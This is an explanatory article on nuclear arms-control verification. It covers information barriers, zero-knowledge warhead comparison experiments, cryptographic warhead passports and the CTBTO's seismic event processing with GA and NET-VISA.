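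The Trilateral Initiative used only three of these attributes: the presence of plutonium, the isotope ratio and the mass. Its experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999, but neither side had approved that system for secret objects. The experts never settled on a single mass threshold because they expected it to vary from one stock of plutonium to another. The initiative ended in 2002 as politics changed in Washington and Moscow. Russian scientists went on to build their own version with American funding and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. It tested for the same three attributes, and the facility certified it for use there.

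Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had attempted such research together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prevents Britain from sharing weapon secrets with Norway. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that each country built a prototype to the joint design, with a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. A green light means the declared radioactive material is present, and a red light means there is too little or none. The unit deletes its data as soon as it shows the result.

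Britain and Norway tried both prototypes in Norway in June 2009, while rehearsing how to dismantle a bomb. To avoid the risk of spreading secrets, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the exercise did not include authenticating equipment supplied by the host, so it tested the procedures more than the physics. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* reports that from 2010 to 2015 the two countries developed the barrier to test plutonium's isotope ratio.

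### Matching a reference warhead

A template test compares an object's radiation with a stored measurement of a reference warhead, so nobody has to negotiate a threshold for each property or state the correct values. American weapons plants used this method to check their own stocks. According to Bukharin, the Radiation Identification System at the Pantex plant in Texas could reliably confirm the type of a warhead or pit, but could not distinguish two warheads of the same type. Another system, which fired neutrons at the object, could detect a difference of about 4 per cent in the amount of nuclear material.

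Sandia added an information barrier to the Pantex method to create TRIS, which Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) present in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes a welded steel case containing two small computers. The "red" computer analyses the secret spectrum, and the "black" one handles the operator's keypad and display. A metal plate separates them, and they communicate by light.

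The red computer divides the spectrum into 16 groups of energies and ignores two that are unreliable. In the others it allows a variation of 1 to 30 per cent, depending on the group. For example, it allows 1 per cent in the group around the main peak of uranium-235, but 20 per cent in one affected by americium, because the amount of americium in plutonium varies. A difference of 5 per cent would therefore be five times the allowance in the first group but a quarter of it in the second.

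Someone could cheat the test by swapping the template, so TRIS signs it. The host and the inspector each contribute a random number, and the device combines them to generate a pair of keys. It signs the template with the private key when it first records the reference warhead, and checking the signature with the public key reveals any later change.

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* describes weaknesses in the design. The circuit that sorted the detector's pulses was outside the protected case, and one chip contained data that the software check did not cover. Sandia designed the next version to correct such faults, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues have since presented a third version in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

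### How barriers fail

A barrier can work as designed and still accept a fake. A plain cylinder of old weapons-grade plutonium metal could pass all six of the Los Alamos tests. The mass threshold is especially easy to meet. Fetter and colleagues estimated that the *Slava*'s warhead held at least 3 kilograms of plutonium. A host could divide that much metal into five pieces that would each pass a 500-gram test. Under a treaty that counted dismantled warheads, the host could claim credit for five while giving up the plutonium of one. The trick would matter less if inspectors also followed each warhead from its missile to the dismantling plant.

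A higher threshold would make the trick harder but reveal more about the real mass, and it might reject genuine warheads. Portable equipment can require an even lower threshold. Plutonium absorbs much of its own gamma radiation, so a detector that relies on gamma rays can only estimate a minimum mass, and Seager warns that its threshold may have to be considerably below the true mass. The two sides also worry about different errors. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host mainly wants to avoid having genuine items rejected, while the inspectors worry about accepting false ones.

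Uranium is harder to test than plutonium. Its most useful gamma rays are weak, and Bukharin reports that by 2001 nobody had found a direct attribute test for highly enriched uranium based on its natural radiation. Researchers proposed looking instead for traces of uranium-232, like those in the *Slava*'s warhead. But Russia may have made some of its weapons uranium without using reactor fuel, and a genuine component made from that uranium would fail the test.

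When a red light appears, the barrier makes it hard to find out why. Langner and colleagues spent a long time tracing intermittent faults in both American prototypes because the faults occurred in secure mode, when diagnostic information was unavailable. They suggested a private display that would show error codes only to the host. That would help with repairs, but during an inspection the monitoring party would still have only the host's word that a fault had caused the red light.

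Templates avoid loose thresholds, but someone has to show that the reference object was a real warhead. If the host supplies a fake, every matching fake will pass. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the template since the device recorded it. The reference could come from a warhead that inspectors have just watched crews remove from a missile, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes on missiles it may need. Inspectors could also give the reference object an attribute test first, but that brings back the problem of thresholds. The template is also secret, and someone must store it safely for years. Physicists have proposed zero-knowledge measurements, which would compare two objects without recording a secret spectrum.

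Even an honest yes or no can reveal something the host wanted to hide. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, point out that a barrier is perfect only if

p(X | Y) = p(X),

where X is the secret and Y is the answer. In words, the monitoring party's estimate of the secret must be the same after the answer as before it. That is impossible if the answer depends on the secret, as an answer about mass must.

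In a simulation to measure the leak, each genuine item contained caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which. The barrier counted gamma rays in one band of energies and reported "valid" if the rate was within an accepted range. The identity of the second isotope was one bit of information, and with one setting of the range, a single answer could leak nearly 0.8 of that bit.

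This figure is based on the worst case for what the monitoring party already knows. If the party has narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt and a fake with yttrium, for example, the word "valid" practically identifies the isotope. The leak was small when the accepted range was very narrow, but narrow ranges also reject genuine items. Even at about twice that width, the barrier rejected 8 or 9 per cent of them.

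Repeated answers can reveal more than a single answer. If the monitoring party could choose a new mass threshold each time, it could halve the range of possible masses with every answer. Seven answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 63 grams. Even a fixed threshold reveals more if the same object is tested many times. Suppose random errors in the measured isotope ratio have a standard deviation of 0.01, and an object passes the 0.1 test 84 times in 100. Its true ratio is then about 0.09, because normally distributed readings fall below the threshold about 84% of the time when the true value is one standard deviation below it.

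The parties can limit these leaks by fixing the thresholds and the number of measurements before the first inspection. They can also set the thresholds so far from the true values that a genuine warhead almost always passes and repeated measurements reveal little. But a threshold far below a warhead's true mass also allows a host to pass off one warhead's plutonium as that of five.

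## Building a device that neither side can rig

When an information barrier is used, both sides have to trust the device that measures the warhead. Whoever supplies the device could have altered it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it, in private, just before the measurement. Only one side can go last, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) treat this as the central difficulty in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. The host worries that a monitoring party that goes last could hide a transmitter in the device, while the monitoring party worries that a host that goes last could install a chip that always turns on the green light.

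Examining the box after the measurement would help, but the host is unlikely to allow it. In *Defining the Questions*, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues assume that no equipment that has recorded secret data may leave the host country or be analyzed by the monitoring party. A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop for nuclear inspectors and engineers, explains that a hidden switch might respond only to some condition of the real measurement, such as a certain temperature. The restriction matters because the monitoring party can no longer open the box by then.

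### Joint design, random copies and split supply

In most past arrangements, one side built the equipment and the other could examine it only late in the process. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design it together, with each able to veto any part it does not understand. Both have much the same requirements, so a simple layout, no spare functions, full documentation and parts that anyone can inspect will reassure both sides.

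Joint design assumes that both sides want the agreement to work, and MacArthur and colleagues set aside the case where one side does not. It also does not protect the device once the design is finished. The host usually supplies the parts, and could secretly study the agreed design for weaknesses and alter chips in the factory. The 2014 paper describes changes to the silicon's chemical make-up, below the level of a single transistor, that inspectors could not reliably detect.

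Random selection is meant to catch these later alterations. The host certifies several identical copies of the device. The monitoring party then picks one for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The host never has to hand over a device that has measured a warhead, and it cannot know in advance which copy will be used for the inspection.

How well this works depends on how many copies the monitoring party dismantles. Suppose the host has rigged one of ten copies. If the monitoring party uses one and dismantles the other nine, the host succeeds one time in ten and otherwise gets caught. If the monitoring party dismantles only one, the host does better to rig five. It then has a 28 per cent chance (5/10 × 5/9) that the copy in use is rigged and the dismantled one is clean.

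The equipment may instead come from the monitoring party, in which case the host does the dismantling. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a version in which the host destroys all but two of n copies and the parties use the last two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at no more than

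p = 2 / [n(n − 1)],

which is 1 in 45 for ten copies and 1 in 190 for twenty. This is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it assumes that a cheat needs two rigged devices. If one were enough to leak a secret, it would survive one time in five among ten copies.

These calculations also assume that dismantling a rigged copy would expose the alteration, and that the copy someone picks is the one that gets used. Hauck and colleagues consulted a psychologist about the second assumption. People often fail to notice a swap when they are distracted, and a host could distract them with a fire alarm or a birthday cake, for example. Stage magicians can also steer a choice by hurrying someone or putting one object within easier reach, and the person will later believe the choice was free. Drawing numbers from a bag would prevent this steering. To prevent a swap, inspectors should put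 each component in a tamper-evident container as soon as they pick it.

Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, split the device between the two sides. Their design builds on TRIS, which has a "red" computer for secret data and a "black" one for the user. In the new version, the host supplies the red hardware, the monitoring party supplies the program that runs on it, and each side supplies its own black computer. The host therefore controls the circuits that could leak a secret, while the monitoring party controls the calculation and reads the result on its own equipment.

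For this to work, the host must be able to read the program well enough to rule out a secret hidden in the result. The monitoring party must also be confident that the host's chip runs the program as written, which is very hard to establish for a modern chip.

### Old processors and punched cards

A modern chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The 6502's designers could not have foreseen its use in inspecting warheads, so they are also very unlikely to have hidden a function in it to rig inspections. But someone could still manufacture a rigged copy today, and both sides must still check the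 software that the processor runs.

In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) added an even older technology, the punched card, to store a warhead's template. The host measures a warhead in private, sorts its gamma rays into 12 groups by energy and punches the 12 counts into the card, along with arbitrary filler.

The inspectors then watch the machine read the card and display its hash. The machine measures a reference warhead the inspectors chose and compares the result with the card. If the two match, the parties write down the hash. At later inspections, the same hash shows that the host has brought the same card. The filler prevents inspectors from discovering the template by computing the hashes of likely counts until one matches.

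To compare an object with the template, the machine calculates

χ² = Σ (N − T)² / T,

where N is the measured count in each group and T is the count on the card. If the card has 10,000 counts in a group and the machine measures 10,200, for example, that group adds 200² / 10,000 = 4. An object fails if the total exceeds 30, which random variation alone would cause for about one genuine object in 1,000. A 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium passed all 100 of its tests, at two to three minutes each. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly from one another, so more of them would fail.

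A card also lets the host reveal part of the template, which TRIS cannot do because it signs the template as a whole. The host covers the card with a mask whose openings expose only the holes both sides have agreed to show. One group in the template consists mostly of gamma rays from thorium, which the machine uses to calibrate its detector. If the host exposes that group, inspectors can check that nobody has hidden another source nearby to upset the calibration.

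In the same paper, Glaser and colleagues state that "no information barrier system has so far been successfully authenticated", meaning that no monitoring party has yet confirmed that such a barrier was genuine and working as agreed. The closest precedent they cite, evidently the Los Alamos demonstration of 2000, fell short because the Russian visitors had no way to authenticate the equipment.

The statement still appears to be true. In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues called ruling out hidden functions in a barrier extremely difficult, and noted that no state had yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. Glaser and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of trusting hardware and software, but the lack of a treaty must also have played a part, because without one neither side has had to decide how much assurance is enough.

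### A measurement that never records the secret

These precautions are for a device that records a secret and then has to hide it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Here the claim is that two objects are identical.

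Their method uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble without any electronics. The bubbles last, so the host can "preload" a detector with some before the inspection. A beam of neutrons then passes through the warhead and adds more bubbles to a row of detectors behind it. Detectors behind dense parts of the warhead gain fewer bubbles because those parts block more neutrons.

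Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end up with 1,000 bubbles. The host knows how many neutrons a true warhead lets through at each position and preloads each detector with enough bubbles to make up the difference.

| Detector | Preload | Added by true warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,150 |
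| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, inspectors see only the number they had already agreed on. The fake lets too many neutrons through in the middle, and this shows up at detector B.

A dishonest host could preload detector B with 250 bubbles to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host has tailored one set to each object, the sets will be swapped half the time. Detector B then shows 1,150 bubbles behind the fake and 850 behind the true warhead. A host that cheats in five rounds has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

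Random variation in the counts could also give away a secret. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17. Inspectors who saw many results could infer the warhead's contribution from that smaller spread. The preload must therefore vary at random too, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever the warhead contributes.

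This method removes much of the original dilemma. After an honest test the detectors contain no secret, so the monitoring party can examine them as closely as it likes. If the host cheats, the uneven counts may reveal something about its objects, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host that mixes up its detectors could reveal the same information.

### Experiments at Princeton, MIT and Sandia

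In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method at Princeton on covered two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. They used seven bubble detectors and an agreed count of 1,191, built up over ten exposures of about four minutes each. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied only as chance would predict. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes: a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was less obvious. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so the team recommended a stricter threshold or more repetition for such cases.

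They also calculated the odds for a host that presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, each with a matching preload, if a mismatched object has a 10 per cent chance of passing. The inspectors choose at random, so one time in ten the reference gets its own preload and the host escapes detection. In the other nine cases, the host still has a 10 per cent chance of escaping. Its total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, before the test is repeated.

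Fast neutrons distinguish isotopes poorly, so a host might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapons-grade. Researchers at MIT addressed this by using gamma rays, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies. In Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, a gamma-ray beam passes through the object, then hits a foil containing the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the object contains, the weaker the foil's glow at that isotope's energies. Only the host knows exactly what the foil is made of, so inspectors can compare the glow from two objects but cannot easily work out what is in either.

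The test objects were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, and the fakes contained lead. Each measurement took about an hour. The team set the alarm at three standard deviations, which a genuine object would exceed by chance about three times in 1,000. Fakes with no uranium differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and a fake with half the uranium differed by 4.6. The genuine object differed by 1.7, more than half the alarm threshold, mostly because the beam changed from one day to the next.

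The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspectors keep the masked spectrum and might be able to work out the object's composition by comparing several peaks. The host can guard against this by adding plates of warhead material without revealing their thickness, so that inspectors can work out only an upper limit on how much of the material the object contains. Real warheads are also much thicker than the test plates. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for one uranium design, but about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

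In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) switched to slower neutrons and cut the time to about five minutes per object. Their reference object was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, which stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. The system rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions. A box of the right materials matched the cylinder from the front, but not when the team turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees. Genuine copies passed at every angle. A warhead's explosives would block most of these neutrons, so a crew would have to remove the plutonium core before testing it.

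Both MIT experiments used digital equipment to record the full spectrum. Kowitt and colleagues replaced it with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival time indicates their energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. Uranium-235 absorbs strongly in the first window, and neither uranium isotope does in the second, so a lower count in the first relative to the second means more uranium-235. Raw signals from the detector, which could contain secrets, pass through only 15 of the parts.

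The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. This result comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable. On another day its output varied by more than 15 per cent. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on fakes of the wrong shape or worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables.

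Sandia physicist Peter Marleau objected to a different feature of the Princeton method, the host's secret preparation of the detectors, which takes much of the measurement out of the monitoring party's control. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes Marleau's alternative, CONFIDANTE, which compares two objects directly. The objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector, which sits inside a rotating cylinder with holes in it. The pattern of holes on one half of the cylinder is the reverse of the pattern on the other, so whenever the cylinder blocks neutrons from part of one object, it lets them through from the same part of the other. If the objects are identical, the detector counts neutrons at a constant rate, and inspectors can watch the data as they arrive.

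In a trial at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the system matched two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide and correctly rejected a pair of different objects. If the objects are misaligned, the changing rate can reveal their outlines, so Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number as they come in. Vavrek and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested the method against a fake with a neutron source of similar shape and strength. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues have since demonstrated a newer version in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025). It also matched identical objects and rejected different ones. They also drew up authentication procedures to help the system gain acceptance in nuclear facilities.

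These results show how clearly a particular fake differed from a particular reference, not how often a system would make errors in use. The Princeton and MIT teams tested only a few objects, none of them a real warhead. Estimating how often a system would wrongly reject genuine warheads would take many measurements of real ones, probably inside a weapons laboratory.

### What simplicity and repetition can do

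The most promising of these designs have simple parts and tests that the parties can repeat. Simplicity reduces what each side has to take on trust. A team can check 500 components one at a time, and anyone can count the bubbles in a detector. But simplicity also limits what the devices can do. The bubble detectors in the Princeton test could not reliably tell one isotope from another, and the MIT circuit has to be physically adjusted or rebuilt to change what it measures.

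Repetition lets the parties build strong evidence from weak tests. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a cheat, five rounds leave the cheat only a 3 per cent chance of escaping. This works only if each round involves a fresh random choice. If every copy of a device has the same hidden flaw, repeating the test will reproduce the same wrong answer. With an ordinary information barrier, each extra answer may also reveal a little more about the warhead. A zero-knowledge test carried out honestly doesn't reveal this information, so the inspectors can repeat it until they are satisfied.

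A proposal from researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy gives up some of this simplicity to avoid needing a reference warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors cannot be sure a reference warhead is genuine, and that it can only be used to verify warheads of the same design. They also note there is still no agreement on how to build an information barrier.

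In this scheme, neutrons from an outside source cause fission in the warhead's uranium. The fission releases more neutrons, which pass through a plastic wall to an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the host fills 60 per cent of them with plastic rods in a pattern it keeps secret, which scrambles the image. A neural network then predicts from the bubble counts whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium. The two sides train the network together on simulated examples and seal it before the inspection.

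The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the system could tell real warheads from decoys. So far it has done this only in simulation, and the paper gives no error rate. The decoys had uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96, for example, or were missing 4 of the core's 12 kilograms. The network is supposed to accept loose pieces of uranium of the right mass and enrichment, which Lyu and colleagues treat as evidence that it ignores secret design details. But this also means that a host could pass off a pile of uranium as a warhead. In effect the scheme is an attribute test, run by a trained network that is much harder to inspect than a tube of gel. Turturica and Iancu's *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) had already proposed using a neural network for this purpose.

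### A passport for every warhead

Even a perfect measurement shows only that one object is a warhead on the day of the test. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes following warheads between inspections with a "warhead passport". Whenever a country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry with the time, place and type of work. It mixes the entry with secret random values and sends its rival a hash of the result. The rival cannot read the entry or tell which warhead it concerns, but the sender can no longer change the entry undetected. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break the chain.

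Each hash comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, a rule might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays a Russian train by a day, Russia cannot produce the usual proof. It must declare an exception and explain it, and the United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission. At agreed intervals, each country can also choose some of the other's old entries and ask to see particular details, such as the location. Another proof shows that the details were in the original entry.

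The two countries do not trust each other's cryptography, so the system computes an American hash and a Russian one and joins them. A cheat would have to defeat both to substitute a false entry. The combination gives less protection against leaks, because a flaw that let someone work backwards from either hash could expose the entry. Producing a proof takes about 33 minutes of computing, and checking it takes less than 25 milliseconds. The team behind the system showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

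The proofs show only that the records follow the rules, so a country could pass with false records. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their own warheads. They argue that neither country would risk filling these with errors, since it could lose track of a weapon, and that a second, false database would be dangerous to maintain. The argument is reasonable for warheads already in the system. But a warhead that a country left out from the start would have no passport, and its rival would have to find it through inspections, satellites or spies.

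## How seismic networks turn signals into alarms

Unlike a warhead detector, which examines one object that both sides have agreed to test, a seismic network has to monitor the whole Earth all the time. Almost everything it records is an earthquake, a mining blast or noise. The stations of the 1996 test-ban treaty send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which belongs to the treaty organisation, CTBTO. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 approved stations out of a planned 321. Of the approved stations, 155 are seismic. The rest detect sound in the oceans or infrasound (very low-pitched sound in the air), or sample the air for radioactivity.

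### One tremor, from the stations to the bulletin

When a magnitude 4 tremor occurs beneath a mountain range, its fastest waves, called P waves, travel through the Earth's interior and reach even distant stations within about 20 minutes. Software compares each station's average ground motion over the last few moments with its average over a longer period. When the ratio passes a fixed threshold, the software records a detection. It also measures when the signal began, how strong it was, which direction it came from and how steeply it arrived.

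Seismometers respond to movements of around a nanometre, and most of their detections have nothing to do with a tremor. Arora, Russell and Sudderth write in *NET-VISA* that as many as 90 per cent are false. The centre's computers have to work out which of the remaining detections came from the same event, a task known as association. A program called Global Association (GA) has done this for more than two decades. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid and, for each cell, searches for detections whose times and directions would fit an event there.

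To locate the tremor, the software starts with a trial position and calculates when the waves should have reached each station. If they arrived two seconds late at one station and two seconds early at another, the source is probably farther from the first station and closer to the second than the trial position is. The software adjusts the tremor's estimated position, depth and time until the calculated arrival times match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

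The first automatic list of events is ready after about an hour. It relies mainly on the primary seismic stations, which send data continuously. The computers then request recordings from auxiliary stations that may also have picked up the events. The computers use this data to produce a second list after four hours and a third after six, according to a timeline in Ali, Qorbani and colleagues' *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC*.

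Analysts then review the third list. They correct arrival times, add signals that GA missed, separate events that it merged and delete events that did not happen. They also search for events that it failed to detect. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, member states receive the result, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, within two days of the event.

A tremor on land can enter the bulletin only if at least three primary seismic stations recorded it. Analysts keep smaller events in a separate, fuller list. In *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023), Nikolova and Spiliopoulos trace the bulletin's criteria to an international trial before the treaty, where the criteria were meant to limit the workload. The share of analysts' events that didn't qualify rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022, as the number of stations grew. A state looking for a very small test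 would therefore do well to check the fuller list too.

### Why half the automatic events are false

GA can easily match two unrelated detections, because many pairs of arrival times would fit an event somewhere on Earth. A third detection is weak confirmation when the network has many stations, because one of them will often have detected noise at the right time. Suppose each station makes 100 noise detections a day, and GA looks for a signal from the event within a particular ten-second window at each station. Any one station has about a 1.2 per cent chance of a noise detection in its window, but the chance that at least one of 50 stations has one is about 44 per cent. Comparing the signals' directions and strengths eliminates many of these coincidences, but GA tests so many combinations that some get through.

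In *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Automatic Nuclear*, Procopio, Young and Lewis measured the automatic system's errors from 1999 to 2009. The system proposed 421,244 events, and analysts rejected 53 per cent of them. The analysts also added 30,606 events that the system had missed, which made up 13 per cent of the final bulletin.

Events based on few stations were the least likely to reach the bulletin. In the third automatic list, 85 per cent of two-station events and 79 per cent of three-station events never did. Some may have been real tremors that too few primary stations recorded, so the 53 per cent probably includes some real events. The figure for missed events also depends on which list the automatic one is compared with. Arora and colleagues put it at nearly a third, probably because they used the analysts' fuller list, which includes smaller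 events.

The system lets through so many false events because missing an explosion would be far worse than wasting an analyst's time. Procopio and colleagues tried to reduce the reviewing work by training a program to predict which events analysts would reject, using 18 features such as the number of stations and the strength of the signal. It was right 83 per cent of the time, which the researchers considered too low because the program might discard a real event of interest.

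### NET-VISA and the evidence of silent stations

Arora, Russell and Sudderth began work on a replacement for GA in 2009. GA builds events from detections that fit together. Their program, NET-VISA, looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections at once, including which stations detected nothing. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X),

where X is a possible set of events, Y is everything the stations reported, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(X) is how plausible those events were before anyone looked at the data. P(Y | X) is how likely the stations were to report what they did if those events really happened. The program searches for the X that makes the product largest.

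The program bases its probabilities on past records. For P(X), it assumes that events of magnitude 2 or more occur 4.6 times an hour on average, and that events become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. For P(Y | X), it estimates how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and distance, and how often the station produces false detections.

A station that records nothing can be evidence against an event. Suppose several detections fit a possible tremor, but two sensitive stations nearby recorded nothing. If each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a tremor, the chance that both missed it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. The lack of a signal at both stations therefore cuts the odds that the tremor happened by a factor of about 100. The lack of a signal at a distant station with only a 5 per cent chance of detecting the tremor would hardly change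 the odds.

Since NET-VISA learns mostly from earthquakes, it might overlook a nuclear test in a region that has none. To prevent this, its designers gave 99.9 per cent of the weight for location to places near past events and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over the Earth. In *Machine Learning at the CTBTO* (2011), Le Bras, Russell and colleagues checked the program on North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009, using only earlier data to train it. It found the test and linked it to detections at 53 stations, compared with 39 for GA. But with so many stations, the evidence easily outweighed the unlikely location. A test small enough to register at only three or four stations would challenge the design more.

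In the first full comparison, NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than GA without adding false ones, on seven days of data it had not been trained on. Le Bras and colleagues broke down the results for a week in March 2009. Of 558 events between magnitude 3 and 4, NET-VISA found 86 per cent and GA 67 per cent. Above magnitude 4, the gap narrowed to 93 per cent against 87. NET-VISA's locations were slightly less accurate. Its average error for the larger events was 78 kilometres, compared with 70 for GA.

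These tests treated the analysts' list as the truth, which probably favoured GA because the analysts had started from its results. A comparison with national earthquake catalogues avoided this problem but made NET-VISA look less impressive. In the continental United States, NET-VISA reported 35 events that week, of which the American catalogue confirmed seven. The analysts reported four, all confirmed. In Central Asia, a regional catalogue confirmed 50 of NET-VISA's 166 events and 35 of the analysts' 74. NET-VISA found more real events in both regions, but someone would have had to weed out many more doubtful ones.

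### From an analyst's aid to the first list

The data centre began running NET-VISA alongside GA in July 2017, and from January 2018 all its analysts used it. After finishing with GA's list, they could call up events that only NET-VISA had found. Ali and colleagues compared the following 1,200 days with two earlier periods of the same length. Analysts recorded 4.6 per cent more events, or about seven more a day. GA's list shrank slightly over those years, so a rise in earthquakes is unlikely to explain the increase.

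NET-VISA mainly improved on GA by finding more events. Between July 2018 and July 2019, its list contained 86 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70 per cent for GA's. It was only a little better at avoiding false events, as 53 per cent of its events did not appear in the bulletin, compared with 56 per cent of GA's.

Ali and colleagues recommended that analysts start with NET-VISA's list instead of GA's. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that NET-VISA built some events that broke the centre's existing criteria, and that enforcing those criteria reduced its performance by 5 per cent. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), by Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, describes a test of the whole automatic chain in which a human analyst judged the results.

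The program had relearned many of its probabilities every week, using the previous 60 days of analysts' work. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (2025), Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues proposed learning them from five to ten years of data and then keeping them fixed for a year or more. The program would then treat similar signals more consistently, which should make its results easier for states to check. But a fixed model can become outdated as stations start and stop operating. Le Bras and colleagues had found that a separate program for spotting false events performed 25 to 30 per cent worse when its training data came from a different period.

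In 2025, Working Group B, the committee of member states that deals with verification, approved the version with long-term probabilities as the analysts' new starting point. CTBTO's annual report, published in June 2026, records this approval but not a completed switch. Analysts will continue to review the list. Much of the software around NET-VISA also needs replacing. In *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data processing systems*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues call the older code brittle and expect work on a new analyst interface to last until 2028.

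States can also run NET-VISA themselves. Poplavskiy, Perez and colleagues list it among the tools in the software package for national data centres. A government that distrusts an event in the Vienna list can process the stations' signed data with the same program and see whether it gets the same result.

NET-VISA works only from detections, so if a signal is too weak to trigger one, the program treats the station as silent. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) presents a successor, SIGVISA, that analyses the full recordings instead. In tests, SIGVISA found many more small events than existing systems at the same level of precision, and reduced the average location error to a quarter of theirs.

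### Setting aside the earthquakes

The mountain tremor now has a location, a time and a magnitude, but its cause is still unknown. The bulletin includes earthquakes, quarry blasts, volcanic activity and meteorites. The next step, event screening, sets aside events whose features fit a natural cause.

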